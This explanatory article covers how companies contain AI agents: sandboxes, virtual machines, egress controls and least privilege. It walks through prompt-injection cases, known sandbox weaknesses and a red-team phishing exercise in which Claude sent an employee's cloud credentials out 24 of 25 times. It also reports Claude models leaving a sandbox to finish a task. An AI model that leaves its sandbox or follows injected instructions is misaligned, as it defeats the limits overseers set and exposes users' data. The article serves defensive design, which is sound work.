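# Containment in company AI safety programmes

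## What it means to contain an AI system

In AI safety, containment means restricting what an AI system can reach, change or send, and enforcing those restrictions outside the model. Companies do this to limit the damage that a mistake, an attack or a badly behaved model can cause.

A firm might set up an office agent by connecting a language model to its sales mailbox, customer database and messaging system, and letting it answer routine enquiries. The agent reads an incoming email, looks up the customer and sends a reply. It could do damage by sending one customer's record to another, or the whole customer list to a stranger. It could promise a discount that nobody approved. If its database login lets it write as well as read, it could overwrite or delete accounts, and because no person performs each step, it could do so thousands of times before anyone looked.

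The model could not do any of this alone. Octopus Deploy, a company that sells tools for releasing software, compares a language model to a function that takes in a text prompt and returns a text response. To act, the model needs *tools*, pieces of code that a surrounding program offers to it. In the office, that program sends the model an employee's request and a list of the tools. The model returns text that names a tool, such as the database lookup, and the customer to look up. The program runs the lookup with a *credential* (a password, key or token that proves identity and grants access), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

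An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person performing each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, adds in its glossary that an agent makes plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes and may delegate tasks to other agents. Ordinary software always sits between the model's text and the database, and a company can place a limit there that does not depend on what the model writes.

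The *blast radius* is the most damage a system could do with the access it has. An office agent that can read one customer's record at a time has a smaller blast radius than one that can export the whole table, and read-only access is safer than permission to delete. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. If *p* is the yearly chance of one serious failure and *D* is the blast radius in money, the expected yearly loss is at most *p* × *D*. Containment mainly reduces *D*, while *p* is mainly reduced by *alignment*, which means both the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend and the training that aims at this.

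When the chance of failure, *p*, falls, a company may be tempted to let the worst-case damage, *D*, grow. Suppose better training cuts the yearly chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which encourages the company to widen the agent's access until the worst case rises from £100,000 to £10 million. The ceiling on expected loss then rises from £1,000 to £10,000 a year. Anthropic reports a similar widening of access. A year before it wrote this account, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of writing such access was routine.

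The office agent also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which instructions placed in text that a model reads lead it to act against its user's interests. An email to the sales department might contain a question about delivery times, followed by an instruction to forward last month's invoices to another address. The program passes the employee's request and the stranger's email to the model together, and the model may follow the wrong one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that monitors email and downloads malware by following instructions in a phishing email. Web search results can also contain such instructions.

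### Two senses of containment, and a different problem

Security teams also use "containment" to mean limiting an attack after it has begun. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, such as by quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. In the next step, eradication, the team deletes the malware, disables the breached accounts and fixes the flaws that let the attacker in.

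In the office, the agent has been allowed to write only to addresses already in the customer database since the day it started work. That rule is containment in the first sense. If the agent writes to strangers anyway and the security team cancels its credential, that is containment in the second sense. The six agencies' guidance uses both senses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building in "containment mechanisms that limit the blast radius", and also recommend testing procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise".

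Most of the engineering belongs to the first sense. Platform engineers build the *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which code runs without free access to the surrounding machine or network. They may use a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which a program called a hypervisor separates from the host. Network staff write the *egress controls*, the rules on what traffic may leave an environment and where it may go. Administrators issue credentials and decide what each one gives access to. The incident response team works in the second sense and starts when monitoring alerts it. Testing covers both senses. A *red team*, people or AI systems assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses, tests the limits, and staff rehearse the response in drills.

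The first kind of work decides how well the second can go. If the office agent shares a login with a dozen other programs, cancelling that login stops all of them, and a manager may hesitate for an hour before agreeing to it. An agent with its own credential is easy to stop. (The *Singapore Consensus* has a further word, "control", for monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. That overlaps with incident response more than with limits set in advance.)

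Containment protects the world from an AI system, which is a different problem from protecting a model's weights against theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Some of the same tools serve both purposes, since an egress control can stop a stolen weights file as well as a leaked customer list, but success at one is little evidence of success at the other. A model whose weights are perfectly secure can still delete a database if somebody gives it the login, and a thief can run a stolen copy without any of the sandboxes and permissions that the company built around the original. The office firm has no weights to lose if it rents its model over the network.

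### Roots in computer security

The problem of using a program without trusting it is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Even if the customer keeps the service away from all other data, it can still do harm by doing the job badly or by leaking its input to its owner. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong outputs, a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

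Lampson listed ways a service could leak its user's data to the service's owner. It could store the data and return it when the owner next calls the service, write it to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary its load on the computer, so that another program can read the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson sorted these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended for communication.

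One sufficient remedy is total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical. Without access to the mail or the database, for example, the office agent could not answer enquiries. He proposed weaker rules that are workable. Any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. So if the office agent passes letters to an outside translation service, the firm's limits do little unless they also cover that service. A confined program must also let its caller determine what goes into its legitimate and covert channels. A firm could follow this rule by fixing the recipient and template of a reply and leaving the agent to fill in a delivery date. Where closing a covert channel would take too many resources, Lampson proposed limiting how much it can carry, which bounds the loss.

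Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes when a program runs, not a property of the program. The same is true of an AI agent. The office model might run under tight limits in one firm and none in another, with identical weights. Writers on advanced AI later studied the confinement problem for systems far more capable than a 1970s service program.

An agent can harm a firm in ways other than leaking information. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, such as a leaked customer list; unauthorised modification, such as an altered account; and unauthorised denial of use, such as a crashed database. The paper also sets out eight design principles, and containing agents relies heavily on three of them.

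*Least privilege* requires that every program and user have only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The office agent needs to read the sales mailbox but not the finance director's. The Australian Signals Directorate gives everyday examples of firms getting this wrong, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix suggests enforcing the limit through the permissions of the user account the agent runs under. The limit then doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

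*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to detect. Suppose the firm keeps an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused, and forgets to add a new supplier. The agent's mail to the supplier fails, somebody complains, and an administrator fixes the list. If the firm instead keeps a list of forbidden addresses and forgets one, mail to that address goes through, and nobody has a reason to notice during normal use.

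*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, the checks can come from a *policy engine*, a program outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario with this fault, in which a customer support agent relies on stored permissions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and the agent keeps performing account operations that should have needed a fresh check each time.

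Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which is hard with agents. When a junior employee asks the office agent for the salary file, the database receives the agent's login, and the agent may have more access than the employee. Security engineers call it a confused deputy problem when someone with few privileges gets a privileged program to act for them. A check on the agent's identity alone will approve the request, so the check must also cover the employee.

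Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look more closely. That seems the right way to treat them when containing an AI system, since a useful agent will often need more access than a cautious administrator would like.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the security risks of agents by where the harm starts. In *user misuse*, the person in charge of the agent directs it to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. In *model misbehaviour*, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. *External attackers* work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses, by prompt injection or conventional hacking.

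Misuse by a user, a mistake by the model and an attack from outside can all end with an office's customer list going to an outside address. A salesman who is leaving for a competitor might ask the agent to send it, an employee might ask the agent to send a partner one figure and the model attaches the whole table, or a hostile email might tell the agent to forward it. Telling these cases apart requires judging intentions, and a filter that looks for hostile instructions in incoming mail would miss the first two. An egress rule doesn't require that judgement, because the mail server refuses to send to any address that isn't on the allowlist, whoever or whatever prompted the message. Anthropic similarly points out that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can send them out, whatever the cause.

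This is the best argument for limiting access first, but it applies only to what the limits prevent. The salesman can still read the records his job requires and copy them by hand, and the agent can still send a false answer to a real customer.

More capable models are not clearly easier to contain. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. It also reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task. If this pattern is general, it favours allowlists over lists of forbidden actions, because an allowlist also blocks actions that nobody anticipated.

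### Who sets the limits, and where the agent runs

A *developer* trains an AI model, and a *deployer* uses one in its work or products. The office firm is a deployer. It has little say over the model's training, but it decides which mailbox the agent reads and which addresses the agent can write to, so most of what it can do about safety is containment. A developer can also work on the model itself, and it has weights to protect. It may also need to write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many developers are also deployers, as Anthropic is when its staff run Claude on internal services.

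The six agencies divide the field differently, into developers, vendors and operators of agents. They call a firm that builds its own office agent on a rented model a developer, even though it did not train the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies differ from Anthropic on how much access to grant agents. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic argues that organisations lose more by not deploying agents as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, and that the engineering task is to limit the damage an agent can do. Anthropic sells agents and has security engineers available to contain them. An ordinary deployer would probably do better to start with the agencies' advice and widen access once the limits have held for a while.

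Where the agent runs also matters. Octopus Deploy distinguishes *local agents*, which an employee sets up on their own machine with their own credentials, from *shared agents*, which a company runs as a service for particular tasks. Local agents tend to have broad access to files, networks and the command line, and Octopus Deploy recommends isolating them. It argues that the word "sandbox" means little for shared agents, because their tools are typical web services that existing security policies can cover. That is fair for the office agent, with its fixed set of lookups and replies, but less convincing for a shared agent that writes and runs new code. Anthropic's claude.ai does this on the company's servers, where each session gets an isolated container with temporary files, partly to protect customers from one another.

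The office agent could run on a salesman's laptop under his login, or as a shared service with its own account. On the laptop, it can reach whatever he can, including files that have nothing to do with sales, but his login keeps it out of his colleagues' mail. As a shared service, it can reach only what administrators grant, but it holds access on behalf of the whole department, so it must check each request against the permissions of the person who made it.

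## Isolating the place where the system runs

An office agent that can only look up customers and send replies has few possible actions. Many agents can also run commands or newly written code, which makes their possible actions practically endless. If a sales manager asks for a chart from twelve monthly spreadsheets, the agent will probably write a small program and run it. That program can open, change or send anything its user account can, unless the company limits the place where it runs.

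### What happens when an agent runs a command

For the chart, the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. The model returns text that contains a command to run the new program.
2. The *agent loop*, the ordinary software that calls the model and its tools, passes the command to the operating system.
3. The operating system starts a *process*, which is a program in the act of running. One process can start others. Installing an add-on that draws charts, for example, may run scripts that the add-on's author wrote.
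4. To open a file or contact another computer, a process makes a *system call*, a request to the *kernel*. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks permissions.
5. The agent loop returns the output to the model.

In many AI agents, the model runs on a remote service and the tools run locally, according to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of how agents use computing resources. Coding agents commonly get a separate environment for each request.

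A company can check the command at step 2, before anything runs, but NVIDIA's red team considers this insufficient. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (NVIDIA, January 2026) explains that the agent loop cannot observe or control a process once it has started, so a permitted command can lead to a forbidden one. Limits at step 4 apply to every process, however it started.

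### Five kinds of isolation

The common kinds of isolation differ mainly in how much of the *host*, the real machine, the agent's code still shares.

An *operating-system sandbox* leaves the process on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. Apple's macOS includes one called Seatbelt, and Linux has tools such as Landlock and bubblewrap. The chart program might be allowed to read the spreadsheets and write to one folder, and nothing else. The program still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the whole machine, and a careless rule exposes whatever it covers. But the sandbox starts in milliseconds, and the user keeps all the usual software. A separate user account for the agent is simpler still, but Nagashima (2026) points out in *Coding Agents in KVM* that the agent can't install system software without administrator rights, and that giving it unrestricted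 rights makes the separation worthless.

A *container* gives a process its own view of files, other processes and the network, and caps its memory and processor time. Developers package the process with the software it needs, which makes it easy to copy but means they must also build and update the package. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). The one based on ordinary containers showed the host's exact kernel version from inside, so any unpatched flaw in the host's kernel was also present in the sandbox. Isolation also depends on how the container is configured. For instance, a container that can reach the host's container-management service may be able to take over the host.

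Google's *gVisor* adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles many of them itself, so the agent's code has a narrower route to the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's own process could make only 84 kinds of system call to the host, while the plain container product had no such filter. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below full virtualisation because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. Some programs fail to run on gVisor because it does not support every system call.

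A *small virtual machine*, or microVM, has its own real kernel and only a few simulated devices. Firecracker is a well-known program for running them. A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes only the guest, and an attacker needs another flaw, in the virtualisation software, to reach the host. The guest doesn't share the host's kernel, but its isolation still partly depends on that kernel. Moore and Zenla (2025) note in *Goldilocks Isolation* that Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, so a serious enough bug in KVM could still expose the host.

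A *full virtual machine* runs a complete operating system, often with a desktop. Nagashima's open-source design gives the agent full administrator rights inside an Ubuntu virtual machine, so it can install what it likes, while the user keeps control of the host. If something goes wrong, the user replaces the whole virtual machine. This setup takes time to boot, uses memory and adds a second operating system to maintain. A flaw in the virtualisation software could still expose the host, and so could any feature that connects the two systems, such as a shared clipboard.

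Running the system on a separate physical computer removes even the escape route through virtualisation software. But as Nagashima stresses, it does not protect passwords stored on that computer or restrict what the system does over the network. The same is true of every virtual machine, so strong isolation cannot replace limits on credentials and network traffic.

### What isolation costs

Vendors often quote start-up time, and the figures look contradictory. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, and Moore and Zenla give these:

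| Kind of isolation | Wang and Zheng | Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | about 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | – |
| Container (Docker) | about 300 ms | 572 ms |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 684 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | about 100 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Container in a small virtual machine (Kata) | – | 1,913 ms |

Firecracker starts three times as fast as Docker in one column and takes four times as long in the other. Moore and Zenla explain that they timed everything up to a running container, whereas the usual Firecracker figure covers only the virtual machine's boot. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves. Neither pair is neutral, because Wang and Zheng built Sandlock and Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a rival product.

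Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Starting a fresh virtual machine for each of thirty commands, at 2.4 seconds each, would take more than a minute. Companies can avoid this delay by starting machines in advance or by keeping one machine for a whole task, though old files, passwords and code build up in a long-lived sandbox. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding virtual-machine sandboxes on a schedule, such as weekly.

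After start-up, isolation adds almost no overhead to pure calculation. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for processor work, and Moore and Zenla found that gVisor and Kata performed within 1% of Docker when checking prime numbers. Firecracker ran at only half Docker's speed, which they attribute to poor use of the available processors in their set-up. The slowdown is greater for work that makes many system calls. When they compiled a Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata each took at least one and a half times as long as Docker.

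Virtual machines also tend to use more memory, because each holds its own kernel and services. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier measurements, finds that containers are generally lighter in memory, storage and start-up, but notes that results change with drivers, storage and network settings. Virtual machines can perform more steadily when other programs on the same host are busy. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a test program beside up to seven others that used memory heavily. Performance fell with ordinary containers and with gVisor. Firecracker was slow at first, while it was being allocated memory, but after that the other programs had no effect on it.

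Whether the overhead of isolation matters depends on how much of its time the agent spends running commands. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while waiting for the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. It also slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%, but the agents spent little time on those. NVIDIA also says that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with that of model calls.

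A slowdown from isolation that the sales manager waiting for a chart would hardly notice can add minutes to a coding agent's task. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured one agent framework on one benchmark and found that work in the operating system took 55 to 60% of the total time. If a ten-minute coding task includes six minutes of running commands, and isolation makes those commands take 50% longer, the task takes three minutes more.

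Inconvenience may well be a larger obstacle to sandboxing than slow speed. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, most of them engineers. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. People who had used sandboxes complained most about network connections, setting up their tools again from scratch, and moving files in and out. Prasakis recruited through personal and university contacts and treats the results as anecdotal. Still, 60% of the people without a sandbox had never considered one, and making sandboxes faster won't change that. A company that wants isolation on its developers' machines should probably supply it already set up.

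### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic chose a different kind of isolation for each of three products. It reported on their performance itself, but was unusually open about what went wrong.

On claude.ai, Anthropic runs Claude's code in temporary server-side containers isolated with gVisor. The code cannot access the customer's computer, but its use for working with the customer's files is limited because there is no lasting workspace. The sales manager would have to upload the twelve spreadsheets and download the chart. Most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and making internal services prove their identity to one another.

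Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs the developer's files and command line to be useful. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Developers soon approved these requests with little attention, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In the sandbox, the agent can read files and can write within the *workspace*, the project's folder, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

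This sandbox has two weaknesses. The agent can still read files unrelated to the project, including stored keys. Also, a process that runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its product for office workers, a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, files and processes. The virtual machine can access only the host folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials never enter it. If Claude misbehaves, it can ruin the selected folder, but it shouldn't be able to reach the rest of the computer unless the user connects more tools.

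These choices match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do. A developer can usually read a command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and tell whether it is safe, but an office worker shouldn't have to. Anthropic argues that if the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, administrators should set a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions. The company counts both too much friction for experts and too much trust in everyone else as failures.

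The rule is sound for office workers but relies too heavily on experts' oversight. A developer who can judge a command may still not look at it, as Anthropic found with its own permission requests. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for developers' coding agents too, because these agents run arbitrary code by design and can therefore expose a flaw in a shared kernel. It seems safer to strengthen isolation for users who lack expertise than to relax it for experts.

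### Why the agent loop moved outside

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. Nothing outside the virtual machine could make an exception, which removed one of Claude Code's weaknesses. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Claude could not respond at all, even to help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

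Other companies divide their agents in the same way. Octopus Deploy quotes OpenAI's advice to keep the agent's loop, approvals and records on trusted infrastructure while the sandbox runs commands and handles files. Red Hat, a business software company, recommends the split for services with many customers, partly because it can keep credentials out of reach of the code the agent writes.

Because the split leaves the loop on the host, Cowork's protection depends on the loop sending every piece of generated code to the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, onto the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they tended to break when it updated, and some needed host programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs and lets administrators decide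 which to permit. This is reasonable for a firm with a careful administrator, but without one, a connector with broad access undoes much of the protection that the virtual machine provides.

### Which files the agent can reach

A virtual machine starts with no access to the host's files. To let the agent work on the spreadsheets, the user *mounts* a folder, which makes it visible inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers three mounting modes in Cowork: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Its business customers can also keep an allowlist of the folders that staff may mount.

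For the chart, the manager could mount the spreadsheets as read-only and give the agent an empty folder for the result. The no-delete mode suits jobs in which the agent must edit existing files. It would stop the agent from deleting last year's accounts, but an agent that can write to a file can generally also replace its contents with rubbish, so the firm still needs backups. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software must find out where the shortcut leads before checking whether access is allowed.

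Some designs avoid giving the agent direct write access to the original files. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can send the agent's writes to a separate layer, leaving the originals unchanged. The user previews the changes and then accepts or discards them. Discarding them undoes only changes to files and can't unsend an email. Nagashima shares no host folders with the virtual machine and has users review and export the results they need. Prasakis instead mounts the current folder automatically for convenience, accepting that the agent may destroy anything in it.

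A project folder often contains settings for the agent itself, which need more protection than the other files. These settings may include standing instructions, start-up commands for connectors, and *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically when some event occurs. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit its own settings could write a command that later escapes its limits, without attacking the sandbox. NVIDIA wants these files closed to the agent even if the user approves access, so that only the user can edit them, by hand.

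### Settings that took effect before consent

Claude Code had a related weakness that did not require the agent to write anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities, and in three of them code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it. When the developer opens the folder, Claude Code is supposed to ask whether they trust it. But the program read the project's settings while starting up, before it asked, and those settings could include a hook, so a stranger's command could run on the developer's machine before the question appeared.

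The trust question worked as designed, but it came too late for answering "no" to protect the developer. The order is especially important for settings because, as NVIDIA notes, they can also list the commands that the agent may or may not run. If software loads them before asking the question, an untrusted project's settings may determine which commands the agent can run.

Anthropic fixed each case by ignoring the project's settings until the user had accepted the folder. It advises other companies to treat opening a project, loading a configuration and listening for connections from the same machine like requests from the internet. A stranger may have supplied the content in all three cases, even though they feel local and therefore safe.

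### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's guidance of January 2026 sets out three controls that its red team considers mandatory and six that it recommends. Most of them concern isolation:

| Control | Status | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access to arbitrary destinations | Required | Network |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Isolation |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Isolation |
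| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Isolation |
| Sandbox the whole development program and everything it starts | Recommended | Isolation |
| Use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | Isolation |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break a limit | Recommended | Permissions |
| Supply only the secrets that a task needs | Recommended | Credentials |
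| Rebuild the sandbox regularly, or use a new one for each task | Recommended | Isolation |

NVIDIA's three mandatory controls do not include a separate kernel. An operating-system sandbox with the right rules could satisfy all three, because the attacks that worry NVIDIA most use ordinary permission to write a file or open a connection and need no kernel flaw. Restricting those permissions should come first, and it is cheaper than moving every developer into a virtual machine, which helps small firms.

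The recommendation to sandbox the whole development program is hard to reconcile with the practice of keeping the agent loop outside. NVIDIA is concerned that many products isolate only command-line tools, while hooks, connectors and file-editing tools run with the user's rights. A loop outside the sandbox can address that concern if it runs no code from the model or the project on the host and applies the sandbox's file limits to its own tools. Local connectors that run on the host do not meet these conditions.

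NVIDIA's red team later tested a range of agents over six months. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* places sandboxing second in its rough order of importance, after restricting who may use the agent. It accepts either a container or a virtual machine, provided it is hardened against escape and cannot change its own configuration. It also advises companies to avoid mounted folders where they can, and never to let an agent write to a place from which another program will later run files.

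### Lost visibility and custom-built parts

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software on staff computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine to isolate it from the host computer, which also prevents the host's security software from detecting anything more than a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is a poor substitute for live monitoring.

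An agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can also change the records the machine keeps about itself, and Nagashima warns against relying on such logs as an audit trail. Records are more trustworthy when they are collected outside the virtual machine, at points its activity has to pass through. Moore and Zenla's Edera, for example, monitors network traffic as it leaves each virtual machine. A company that adopts strong isolation should plan for this kind of monitoring at the start, especially if its regulators or customers expect it to watch every machine.

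Anthropic also found that the parts it had built itself were the weakest. Across the three products, its hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor did not fail. The failures were in its own additions, including code that loaded settings too early and a custom program that filtered network traffic. Anthropic argues that widely used components are stronger because they have survived years of attack by capable adversaries. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of failures at one company.

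Established components have flaws as well. Moore and Zenla list seven vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 that let code escape from containers. Age and wide use make a component safer only if its fixes are installed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers coordinated disclosure of a flaw with an isolation engine's developers, the fix was typically ready on the day of publication, but sandbox products built on those engines took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. One engine had no published vulnerabilities, but they don't count this in its favour because they found no academic study of it and no continuous automated testing by its developers. A firm choosing a sandbox would learn more from asking which engine version it contains and how quickly updates arrive than from counting its known flaws.

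## Controlling what can leave

A sandboxed agent that legitimately holds secrets can still leak them if it has internet access, as the security company Sophos points out in an SC Media article. Companies use egress controls to prevent this.

Suppose the program that draws the sales manager's chart tries to fetch exchange rates from a website. It looks up the site's name to get a numerical address, opens a connection to that address and sends a request. The request names a page or function on the site, and may carry a login and data, such as a file to upload. A company can block traffic at any of these steps. Checking the contents of the request gives the company the most information for deciding whether to block it, but takes the most work.

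### No network, an allowlist or an inspecting proxy

The simplest rule is to give the sandbox no network access, so that nothing inside can send data directly to an outside computer. The agent still returns its answer and any files it made, so private data can leave later if an employee forwards them. Without a network, the agent can't install missing software or look anything up online. The block has to cover name lookups too, since a misconfigured lookup service gave one of OpenAI's models limited internet access in September 2026. Claude Code's sandbox applies this rule by default, but SC Media points out that users have to switch the sandbox on, as they do in most agent products.

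Refusing all connections except those on an allowlist stops the agent from sending the customer list to an unknown server. It does not limit what the agent sends to a listed server, and an entry for a website usually covers every account and function on that site.

A *proxy* is a program that passes traffic between the sandbox and the outside. A basic proxy checks only the destination, because encryption hides the rest of the request. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, examines it and encrypts it again before sending it on. It can allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads, or refuse a request that uses the wrong account. It still lets through private data that fits the permitted form, such as a customer's name typed into a search box. It also decrypts any secrets in the traffic, so a fault in the proxy can be serious.

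An inspecting proxy can also limit how much data leaves, as Lampson proposed for covert channels. If it allows 100 requests a day of up to 1 kilobyte each, at most 100 kilobytes can leave daily. A list of 10,000 customers at 100 bytes each would take ten days to send, which gives staff time to notice. A volume limit is much less effective at protecting credentials, because a password would fit in the first request.

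### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term *lethal trifecta* for three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect the requested data and send it to the stranger. It does so using the user's access permissions, and the user may never notice. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

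Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extends the idea to other kinds of damage. As SC Media summarises it, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrusted inputs, it accesses sensitive systems, and it changes state externally. An agent that reads customers' emails and can delete their accounts, but can't send anything out of the firm, lacks the full trifecta. It still breaks the Rule of Two, because deleting accounts counts as changing state and a hostile email could trigger it.

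Both ideas assume that some prompt injections will succeed. SC Media cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested. It also reports that a Google study of public web pages found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026, but acknowledges that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations.

The office agent that answers customer email has all three capabilities. Removing each one costs the firm something different:

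| Capability removed | How the agent then works | What a hostile email could still do | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It answers from the public price list and delivery terms | Prompt a false or embarrassing reply | Answers about orders, invoices and accounts |
| Untrusted content | Employees type in requests, and the agent never reads customers' emails | Nothing, unless its text reaches the agent another way | Automatic handling of incoming mail |
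| Outside communication | It drafts replies, and an employee checks and sends them | Put private data in a draft | Replies outside office hours, and staff time |

To satisfy the Rule of Two by the last route, the firm would also have to stop the agent from altering accounts or placing orders.

Untrusted content is hard to remove completely. The customer database may hold text that customers wrote, such as delivery notes, and Anthropic warns that auditing a connector doesn't audit the data that comes through it. The firm could have a second agent read each email and pass on only an order number and a type of question. Anthropic sees value in this arrangement but warns that it creates a new route for injection if the main agent trusts the second agent's output more than the email itself. Ordinary software should check that the order number is a number and that the question is one of the permitted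 types. Customers with unusual questions would then have to wait for a person to reply.

Having employees send the replies is safer but slow. If the firm receives 200 emails a day and each draft takes a minute to check, checking them all takes more than three hours. Employees may also start approving drafts without reading them, as developers did with Claude Code's permission requests.

SC Media argues that the danger comes from the things people want agents to do: read their data, understand outside information and act. It adds that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted agents until they were useless. This is a fair objection to applying either rule mechanically, and a firm can often narrow the capabilities instead.

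For example, the office software could identify the customer from the sender's address, give the agent only that customer's record and allow a reply only to the address on file. A hostile email could still take over the agent, but the worst leak would be a customer receiving their own data. The risk of leaks is therefore small, even though the agent still has all three capabilities and breaks the Rule of Two. However, the agent could not help customers who write from a new address or whose question involves somebody else's order. Counting capabilities is a quick way to find a dangerous design, but the firm still has to work out what could leak.

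Neither idea covers every source of harm. An agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong account, and a departing salesman can ask it for the customer list.

### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, during an internal red-team exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary collaboration request, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine instructions, but when the employee ran it, Claude also sent the employee's stored cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. In a real attack, the recipient could have used the employee's cloud access until someone revoked it.

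The exercise repeated one prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how often a company's employees would fall for such an email, or how often other prompts would work. But it shows that the model provided almost no protection in this case. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user appears to want, and here the user had supplied the instructions. It believes a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

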